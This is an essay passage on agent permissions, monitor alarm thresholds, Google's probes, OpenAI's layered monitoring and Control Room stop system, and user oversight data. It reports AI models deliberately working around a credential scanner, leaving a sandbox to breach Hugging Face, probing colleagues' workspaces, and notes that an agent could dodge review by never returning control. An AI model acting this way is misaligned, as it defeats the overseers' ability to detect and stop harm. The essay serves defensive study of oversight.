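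Noyan's 2026 design combines task rules with a fixed role. The agent gets a permission only if its department may have it, a small language model predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the agent's other permissions. Noyan tested the design on 100 tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, such as reading a database or sending external email. Compared with giving the agent all 15, department roles alone removed 27.9% of its access, weighted by risk, and roles and task predictions together removed 84.4%.

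But 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes those mistakes. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and grant few unnecessary ones. None of the versions met both conditions. Noyan's permissions are also coarser than Progent's. In the invoice example, they might prevent the agent from sending email but could not restrict its access to one folder.

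### Wrong rules, vague tasks and tired reviewers

A checker enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, finds that every enforcement paper it covers assumes somebody has written the policy correctly. Models often write policies incorrectly. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes rules that were valid code but permitted too much. For example, a policy for "the assigned nurse" became a rule for all nurses. When a model wrote the rules directly, it left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depended on who owned something. A similar mistake with "summarise my invoices" would give the agent access to everyone's invoices.

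Models are also inconsistent. When Sharma and colleagues reran each defence on identical inputs, between 2% and 9% of the decisions changed. An auditor who approves a policy therefore cannot assume that the same request will produce the same policy again.

Vague requests make it harder to write access rules for each task. "Deal with this week's invoices" might mean filing them, querying them or paying them. A policy that forbids payments would block those that some users wanted, and one that allows them would let the agent pay Acme's fraudulent invoice. Rewording alone seems to matter less. When Sharma and colleagues had a model rephrase every task but keep all the names, amounts and addresses, unnecessary access changed little. The problem with vague requests is missing information, which a better policy-writing model cannot supply unless it asks the user.

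A company would have too many policies for people to review. If 500 employees each gave an agent 20 tasks a day, reading all 10,000 policies at one minute each would take 167 hours, a full working day for about 21 people. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest storing policies for common situations, so a reviewer might approve one template for summarising invoices and let the software fill in the week. This is probably more practical, but the company would then be writing rules for types of task, as Dayos did with its IT requests.

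Reviewing only the expansions would also reduce the work, but users may not review them well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. One group approved or refused every action. Another first wrote standing rules for four categories, such as spending money and deleting things, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the agent then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. Some later participants were assigned only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully randomised, but it is still a reason to doubt that users will refuse most bad expansions when asked.

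*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) solves a narrower problem, which is that an agent might change a request after the user approves it. The system ties each approval to the exact request, including the recipient and the version of the file. If the agent then changes the recipient, a separate program refuses to send the message. This doesn't help if the user approved the wrong recipient.

### A fixed outer limit

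The usual reply to these problems is that generated rules should only narrow a fixed outer limit. For example, the company might never let its accounts agent email outside addresses or make payments on its own. If the model wrongly permitted email in the invoice task, Acme's attempt to have the invoices sent outside would still fail, but the agent could send them to the wrong colleague.

Fixed limits can be effective without per-task rules. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into fixed checks on an agent's actions. In tests, the share of changes that violated policy fell 26-fold on airline tasks and 4.5-fold on retail tasks. The airline agent also completed more tasks, while the retail agent's completion rate did not change significantly.

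Progent also supports fixed rules, and the rules it generates for a task can't override a fixed ban. But if the fixed rules explicitly allow an action, Progent doesn't check it against the task's rules. Shi and colleagues used fixed rules in their AgentDojo tests to allow read-only tools they considered harmless. If a company did the same for reading files, the agent in the invoice example could read every folder. Fixed rules that set an outer limit therefore have to contain only bans and leave everything else to the task's rules.

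A limit wide enough for all of a department's work doesn't restrict any one task much. An attacker who can influence the task description can deceive Noyan's task model. The system would then depend on the department's role, which left 72% of the risk-weighted access in place. An outer limit also can't restore a permission that the generated rules wrongly removed.

Noyan tried to tighten the limit by banning dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. Without the task model, these bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, and failed because the department's role included both. Noyan proposes applying the ban only when an agent that has used one of the permissions tries to use the other.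 In principle, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks could then go ahead, but Noyan has not yet tested this with a running agent.

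## Should a monitor raise the alarm at the same level everywhere?

An agent that leaves a rival's invoice out of a summary breaks no access rule, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might catch the omission. Most monitors give a score, so somebody has to choose the score at which the system stops the action. Decision theory gives a way to work out how much this threshold should differ between deployments.

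### Deriving the threshold

Let M be the cost of a miss, when a harmful action goes ahead, and F the cost of a false stop, when the monitor blocks a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the action has probability p of being harmful, allowing it costs pM on average and stopping it costs (1 − p)F. Stopping is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F/(F + M)

If letting a harmful action through is 999 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, for example, the monitor should stop any action with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

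A monitor's score is rarely a true probability, partly because its training data usually contain a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. It helps to separate how common harm is from how suspicious a particular action looks. The base rate, π, is the share of actions that are harmful. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the action is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the evidence are the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). Stopping is cheaper when those odds exceed F/M, so the rule becomes:

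likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (1 − π)/π

Here is the rule applied to two invented deployments, counting honest mistakes as harm:

| | Chat service | Agent with production credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of harm (π) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of a miss (M) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of a false stop (F) | 1 | 50 |
| Stop if the probability of harm exceeds | About 0.1% | About 0.005% |
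| Stop if the likelihood ratio exceeds | About 100 | About 0.05 |

The chat service should stop an answer only on strong evidence. For the production agent, the required ratio is below 1, so the monitor should stop even an action that looks more innocent than average. It should let the action through only if the evidence is at least 20 times as probable from a harmless action as from a harmful one. In practice, this means holding every action the agent takes until there is enough evidence to clear it.

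The two ratios differ by a factor of 2,000. The costs account for a factor of 20, and the base rates account for the remaining factor of 100. The effect of base rates is easy to overlook because discussions of tailoring usually concentrate on the stakes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its setting, which is an argument about M. Two deployments with identical stakes can need very different thresholds if harm is much more common in one of them.

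Any shared threshold would suit at least one of these deployments badly. At a threshold of 100, the production agent could do almost anything that didn't look blatantly harmful. At 0.05, the chat service would block every answer that its monitor couldn't confirm as harmless. In the terms used earlier, both deployments can still have the same requirement, to stop an action when stopping it has a lower expected loss than allowing it, with only the setting changed.

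The rule's main weakness is that its inputs are uncertain. A tenfold error in the base rate changes the required ratio tenfold, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If harm occurs once in 100,000 actions, a company must watch about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of encountering at least one case, and its monitor might miss it. Attackers can also raise the base rate suddenly. The rule is therefore more useful for showing that two thresholds should be far apart than for setting either one precisely.

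M should also include only the harm that stopping would still prevent.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The production agent takes 1,000 harmful actions in every million. The monitor catches 900 of them but also flags 9,990 harmless actions, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. The chat service gives ten harmful answers in every million. The monitor catches nine of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless answers, so about 0.09% of its alarms are correct, or one in 1,100.

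This monitor should not make the decision alone in either deployment. An alarm is 90 times as probable from a harmful action as from a harmless one (90% divided by 1%), just below the ratio of 100 required for the chat service. Silence is about a tenth as probable from a harmful action as from a harmless one (10% divided by 99%), and that ratio is still too high to clear an action by the production agent.

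One remedy is to respond to an alarm with something less disruptive than a stop. F depends on the response, and it is very small for running a better monitor as a second check, so the threshold for that check can be much lower than the threshold for blocking. If the second monitor has the same accuracy and makes unrelated mistakes, alarms from both have a combined ratio of 8,100, which is easily enough to block an answer in the chat service. Assuming unrelated mistakes is generous, but even a partly independent check would help.

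The right alarm threshold also depends on the length of the task. With a 1% false-alarm rate per action, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. A threshold that rarely interrupts a chat could therefore interrupt most long coding sessions. Raising it for long sessions would reduce the interruptions, but an agent that keeps working also has more chances to do harm. It may be better to judge the session as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it to some staff after adding monitoring of the agent's whole course of action.

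### What happened to Google's monitors in new conditions

Choosing a threshold is harder still if the same monitor score means different things in different settings. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that look for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most were probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check the same prompt. The probes covered only users' prompts, not Gemini's responses.

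Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and chose the thresholds using short prompts alone. They then tested the probes under different conditions. Some test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, with a malicious request before, after or inside ordinary code. In other tests, a conversation began innocently and became malicious over several turns, or Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote an attack as part of a story.

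| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe that adds up the highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
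| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

These monitors seem to perform almost equally on short attacks, but on long prompts two of the probes miss nearly every attack and another raises an alarm on four out of five harmless prompts. Averaging scores over 900,000 tokens hides an attack because a malicious request hardly changes the average. A probe that takes the highest scores instead raises more false alarms as prompts get longer, since harmless text has more chances to produce a high score. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average, which avoids most of both problems.

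These figures come from one threshold per probe. A separate threshold for long prompts might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, though probably not all of it. Kramár and colleagues instead improved the shared mechanism. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither fix helped much against multi-turn or rewritten attacks, and no monitor was best on every test.

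The false alarm rate also depended heavily on the type of user. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests but on 6.7% of legitimate short questions about cybersecurity. With the same monitor and threshold, a security firm would therefore see about ten times as many false alarms as an ordinary business. The firm's requests also look more like attacks, so raising its threshold would let more real attacks through. Verifying who the firm's staff are might help more than adjusting the score.

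Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by a rule much like the one above. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, which amounts to requiring a likelihood ratio of 10. If a missed attack were 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold would suit a service where about one request in 10,000 is an attack.

An earlier version used a weight of 50 instead of 10. Its selected design raised false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary short requests but missed 16.7% of short attacks and 69.6% of rewritten ones. The later version raised the false alarm rate by about half a percentage point and missed roughly half as many short attacks. On a service with a million requests a day, that increase would mean about 5,000 more false alarms a day. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the flagged requests. Google could block them, or it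 could send them to a second monitor without the users noticing.

In the tests, when the selected probe classified the clear cases and passed fewer than 10% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, but the saving in cost is clear. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

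Anthropic's monitors also start with probes, but according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, these read all the model's layers instead of one, cover answers as well as prompts, and look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probes did well against people trying to defeat them. Google's task was harder because attack requests resemble ordinary security work. Good results for one type of harm are therefore weak evidence about the right threshold for another.

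A new model can make a monitor less reliable even if the deployment stays the same. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors. If the trend continues, OpenAI expects to be significantly less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. A company that kept last year's threshold for this year's model might see fewer alarms and wrongly conclude that the model behaved better.

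Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warned in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers gain opportunities when safeguards developed in training do not carry over to the varied settings of real use. Google's results are a clear example. They show that developers need to test a monitor in each important setting, but not that each setting needs its own monitor.

### The cost of splitting the evidence

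Separate monitors need separate evidence, which quickly becomes scarce. Suppose a monitor catches every attack in 300 tests. A monitor that misses 1% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the tests show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%.

Suppose a company builds ten monitors for ten contexts and divides the same 300 tests between them. When a monitor misses nothing, the upper bound on its miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. With no misses in 30 tests, each monitor's miss rate could still be nearly 10%. To bound each one near 1%, the company would need 3,000 tests in total.

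Real test sets can be this small. The percentages that Kramár and colleagues report for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are consistent with a set of 61 conversations. Under the earlier weights, three of their probes raised no false alarms on that set, but the true rate could still be almost 5%. They also could not tell which of their three best designs was best, even though they were working on one type of harm for one company.

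These tests need harmful cases, which are too rare for companies to collect by waiting. At the chat service's base rate, collecting 300 real cases would take about 30 million answers. Developers therefore write attacks or generate them with a model, but these may not resemble what attackers do in a particular hospital or bank.

Combining the tests can hide a high miss rate in one context. If one monitor passes 30 tests in each of ten contexts, the company can put an upper bound of about 1% on its average miss rate. But a 1% average is compatible with a miss rate of 10% in one context and zero in the other nine, and that one context could be the agent with production credentials.

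Partial pooling is a statistical compromise between these approaches. Each context gets its own estimate, which starts at a shared average and moves away from it as the context's own data accumulate. A simple version counts the shared average as a number of extra tests. Say the average miss rate is 2%, and the company counts this as 100 tests with two misses. A hospital finds three misses in 30 tests. Its own miss rate is 10%, but the pooled estimate is (2 + 3)/(100 + 30), or about 4%. Once the hospital has recorded 100 misses in 1,000 tests in total, its estimate rises to (2 + 100)/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

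The more miss rates differ between contexts, the less weight the shared estimate deserves. If miss rates were nearly the same everywhere, counting it as 100 extra tests might give it too little weight. But Google's selected probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and 26% in multi-turn conversations, and with differences like these the shared estimate should count for much less. A company with only a handful of contexts can't estimate this variation well.

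Partial pooling is also least reliable where a context is exceptional, because it pulls the estimate towards the average until enough local data arrive. A hospital deployment with an unusual mix of tools may therefore look safer than it is. Where a miss would be catastrophic, it is worth running enough local tests to avoid depending on the average.

Tailoring a threshold takes much less work than tailoring a monitor. A company that stores the scores from its tests can recalculate the misses and false alarms at any threshold without running the tests again. It can also use an attack found in one deployment to improve the monitor for all of them. This favours one well-tested monitor with several thresholds, unless tests show that the monitor's scores no longer separate harmful from harmless actions in some context, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix.

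### OpenAI's shared monitor with different routes

OpenAI now does something like this across its own work, but it used to monitor too selectively. It concentrated on internal deployments of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest workloads. Diario TI (2026) reports in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. Leaving a workload unmonitored is equivalent to setting an infinitely high alarm threshold for it, and OpenAI did so because it misjudged the risk.

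In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that works in stages. Detectors read the model's activations at every token it produces and send suspicious cases to increasingly expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert involved a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The threshold rule likewise recommends pausing in doubtful cases when a miss would do much more harm than an interruption.

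OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) followed on 29 October with a system of four layers. NDTV Profit describes how different kinds of traffic pass through them:

| Layer | What it does | Which traffic it handles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes look for anything suspicious | Monitored traffic other than frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex |
| 1 | A language model reviews recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Cases from the probes, a random 5% of what the probes pass, and all the traffic that skips them |
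| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation | Cases that the reviewer flags |
| 3 | An automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence | Sensitive workloads, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, which makes sense when an alarm only triggers another automated check. Frontier training and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which uses more computing power, so the reviewer also sees cases the probes would have missed. A company would not do this everywhere because of the computing power required. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the reviewer uses a quarter as much computing power as the traffic it reviews. Reviewing everything would then add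 25% to the original computing power. If the probes flag 10% of traffic and the reviewer also checks a random 5% of the rest, it handles 14.5% of the total and adds less than 4%.

The random sample exists because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It works well for measuring common mistakes but is unlikely to catch rare ones. If the probes miss a single harmful episode, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it too. The probes would have to miss 59 episodes before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

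The timing of reviews also differs between kinds of traffic. For frontier training and internal Codex use, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the version in use until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also delay its review indefinitely by continuing to work without handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

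If the next check, the alert and the staff's decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could work for 90 minutes after its first harmful action. OpenAI's alerts usually arrive sooner, and the response may be fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion. But it is far too slow to prevent a deletion or a payment, so the production agent needs a check before it takes either action.

OpenAI's paging rules are the clearest example of alarm levels that differ by deployment. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every workload. Alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, those from most other traffic only during working hours, and those from internal Codex use not at all. A high F would justify this, since waking engineers for nothing burdens them and teaches them to ignore alerts. But a 40-hour working week covers less than a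 quarter of the hours in a week, and internal Codex agents can have access to the company's code and infrastructure, so a miss there could probably do serious harm. The arrangement probably reflects the number of false alarms the monitors still produce more than a judgment that the risk is low.

By October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It was also monitoring all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of the models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. In August, before it described the four layers, OpenAI estimated the overhead of monitoring at 20%. At that rate, a company with a fixed supply of chips that monitored everything would have about a sixth less computing power for its other work. Selective monitoring uses less computing power, but it is safe only if someone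 can predict which workloads to leave out.

OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying the same incident. The company has not published detection rates, so outsiders cannot work out whether its thresholds are sensible.

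An alarm can also have different consequences in training and in use. If a model earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore keeps training samples that a monitor flags and leaves their rewards unchanged. The alarm goes to investigators, who may pause the run, but it doesn't directly teach the model what to conceal.

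Some customers get an adapted version of the system, which covers the use of tools by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces has this monitoring for requests with tools, but an older one does not, and agreements not to retain a customer's data can limit how much context the monitor has. The adapted version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. The customer then has to deal with false alarms, and whether anyone responds to a real one at night depends on the customer's staffing.

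## Who can stop the system, and should stopping work the same way everywhere?

The user is usually the first person who can stop an agent. At launch, Claude Code relied on users to do this through the permission prompts described earlier. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts.

If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share, so that figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic was more worried that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. An approval late in a long session was therefore weaker evidence that the action was safe than one at the start.

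Anthropic first responded by prompting users less often. The number of prompts fell by 84% after it added the sandbox, and those that remain should mostly concern actions beyond the sandbox's limits. If users now refuse a larger share of prompts, that would be a good sign that they are reading them again.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's supervision of agents changes with experience. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the programming interface they could see only individual tool calls, such as a request to run a program or send a message. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading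 the underlying data.

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

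This is plausible, but the comparison may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who used Claude that much may have trusted it more from the start.

Most interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who stops Claude for being slow is watching it, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions users catch.

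Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user might see a bad command only after it had run. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to work less well as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

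Claude also stops to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic counts these stops as a form of oversight but warns that Claude may ask at the wrong moments. The stops also don't help when Claude is confident but wrong.

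The data from other companies' agents are less detailed but cover more kinds of work. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. These figures for human involvement are probably too high, since Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none.

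Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is still eight a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. If a product could reliably recognise irreversible actions and ask users only about those, they might read the prompts. The proportion would vary by deployment. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and an agent that mainly sends payments would have to ask far more often.

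Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. This distinction affects any legal duty of human oversight. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, so its advice deserves some scrutiny. Its evidence is fairly good for programmers but much weaker for everyone else.

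### Programmers and office workers

Programmers can usually judge a command, while office workers often can't. Programmers can also check the result, because software is unusually easy to test, compare with earlier versions and review before release. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort, or as much expertise as doing it.

Office workers can still be good supervisors. An accountant is more likely than a programmer to notice that a payment is going to the wrong supplier, but the prompt shows the accountant a command instead of a payment. A better prompt would give the supplier, the amount and the account. The payment software should write this description, not the agent, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction might describe the payment misleadingly.

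Users can't judge some actions, even when a prompt explains them clearly. Few accountants, for example, could say whether an agent should change a network setting. An administrator should set fixed limits on such actions in advance, as Anthropic recommends for Cowork.

### Automatic approval

Claude Code's Auto mode reduces the number of prompts further by having a model approve the safer actions. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of benign commands. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for.

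At that rate of false blocks, a session with 100 harmless commands has a 33% chance of at least one needless interruption, which is far better than dozens of prompts. Auto mode may also review actions better than many people do. In Yan's study, participants who reviewed every action still let through 40% of the excessive ones. The two tests used different actions, though, so they don't show which reviewer is better.

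A 17% miss rate is still too high where one mistake could be very damaging. If an agent attempted ten overeager actions, Auto mode would have only a 16% chance of catching all ten, assuming its errors were independent. The right amount of approval depends on how tightly the agent is contained. Anthropic intends Auto mode for cases where limits in the agent's environment are unavailable. Where those limits are tight, it is willing to drop approval altogether and provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended.

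### Pausing a long task

A reviewer who checks actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI encountered this with the long-running model it withdrew from internal use. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model deliberately worked around the scanner.

OpenAI then added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

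The user set the task, so they are a sensible person to clear a false alarm. But the user also wants the work finished, and the harm may fall on someone else. In one of the incidents that the new safeguards missed, the model tried and failed to get into computing workspaces belonging to other OpenAI employees. The user shouldn't be the only person who decides whether to overlook that.

The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that when safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra intervene in ChatGPT or Codex, they may request a review, while a task sent through the programming interface just stops. This is probably because an automated service often has nobody waiting to respond. Developers who use that interface therefore have to make their own plans for recovering from stops, including those that interrupt legitimate work.

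### How Control Room stops a research job

In OpenAI's September training incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, until someone shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left staff unsure whether they should have stopped it.

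In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research workload that requests output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. Raj describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves an agent, it also needs an approved safety case.
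2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the engine produces the output.
4. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier. A researcher can do the same.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses the job's later requests.

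According to the Indian technology site CIOL, the refusal applies to all models and engines under the same identifier, so a job can't continue by switching to another model. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no further model output, so OpenAI doesn't need the job to obey a shutdown instruction.

This also limits what Control Room can do. If the model has already started a program that deletes files, cutting off the model's output would presumably not stop the program. Containment still has to restrict what such a program can reach.

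A model can continue producing output for up to 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. The delay comes from a cache that OpenAI uses to handle the volume of permission checks. Presumably, engines reuse a recent approval for a short time instead of checking with Control Room again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

A faster switch would have made little difference in September, because most of the delay came from confusion about the decision. The alert came about 12 minutes after the request that caused it. If the monitoring system had then ordered the stop through Control Room, model output would have ended within 13 minutes of that request. If staff had first spent the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm, output would have ended after about 43 minutes.

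OpenAI has since removed some of that confusion. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This trigger is fairly easy to define in an environment that is supposed to be offline, but it would make no sense for an agent whose job is to browse the web.

Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning that if an engine can't get authorisation because Control Room is down, it rejects the request. A fault or deliberate interference would therefore halt research instead of letting it continue without a way to stop it. At the time of the announcement, this already applied to OpenAI's frontier research, and the company expected to cover the rest of its research within days.

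OpenAI put the check in the inference layer because research jobs are a poor place for a critical safeguard. Many teams write these jobs, which change often and may contain bugs. If each job had its own stop function, one team's mistake could make its job impossible to stop remotely. The inference layer has fewer code paths, all centralised and uniform. Researchers can keep varying their jobs as long as every job has to get model output from an engine that makes the check.

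An engine without the check would be a way around the whole system, so OpenAI continuously tests for unauthorised engines. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published an independent assessment of possible bypasses, or figures for how often Control Room has stopped jobs and how many of those stops followed false alarms.

Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI serves to other customers. Those run on more centralised infrastructure, which already had a way to take a model out of service. OpenAI can therefore stop its models in both places, but it uses different mechanisms.

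### When stopping does harm

Control Room's fail-closed design suits research because researchers can rerun an evaluation, so the main loss from a mistaken stop is usually time and computing power. In other deployments, an abrupt stop could cause the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent.

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A chat service can reach one simply by having the model stop writing, and the user loses only part of an answer.

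Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. If someone stops it after it has deleted the old records but before it has finished writing the new ones, the business loses data. Databases offer some protection through transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But a transaction normally covers only one database, and it can't reverse card charges the agent has made or receipts it has sent.

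An industrial controller is even harder to stop safely. If an AI system adjusts the flow of coolant in a chemical plant, stopping it could mean leaving the valve where it is, closing it or opening it fully. Any of these might be dangerous, depending on the reaction taking place. The plant needs a stop that hands control to a simpler automatic controller or a trained operator, and engineers have to design that handover in advance.

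Restarting can do harm too, as one of OpenAI's outages illustrates. A circuit breaker had paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to models. During the pause, automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker released these changes, they all ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

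The outage involved ordinary infrastructure software, but an agent with a queue of tasks could cause the same problem. Suppose a company pauses its purchasing agent for a day and staff place the urgent orders by hand. If the agent resumes with yesterday's queue, it will place those orders again. Before a restart, someone has to check what has changed and discard the tasks that no longer apply.

The cost of stopping also affects when to stop. In the earlier example of an agent with production credentials, a false stop cost 50 and the threshold for stopping was a 0.005% chance of harm. If an abrupt stop ruins a half-finished change and costs 5,000 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.5%. If the company can stop the agent without ruining unfinished work, it can act on much weaker suspicions.

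### One power to stop, several procedures

The power to stop a system can be the same everywhere even if the procedure differs. In every deployment, somebody should be able to cut off the model without its cooperation, and should know in advance that they are allowed to do so. What happens next has to suit the work. These are possible procedures for some of the deployments above:

| Deployment | What an abrupt stop could leave | Possible stopping procedure | Who decides whether to resume |
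|---|---|---|---|
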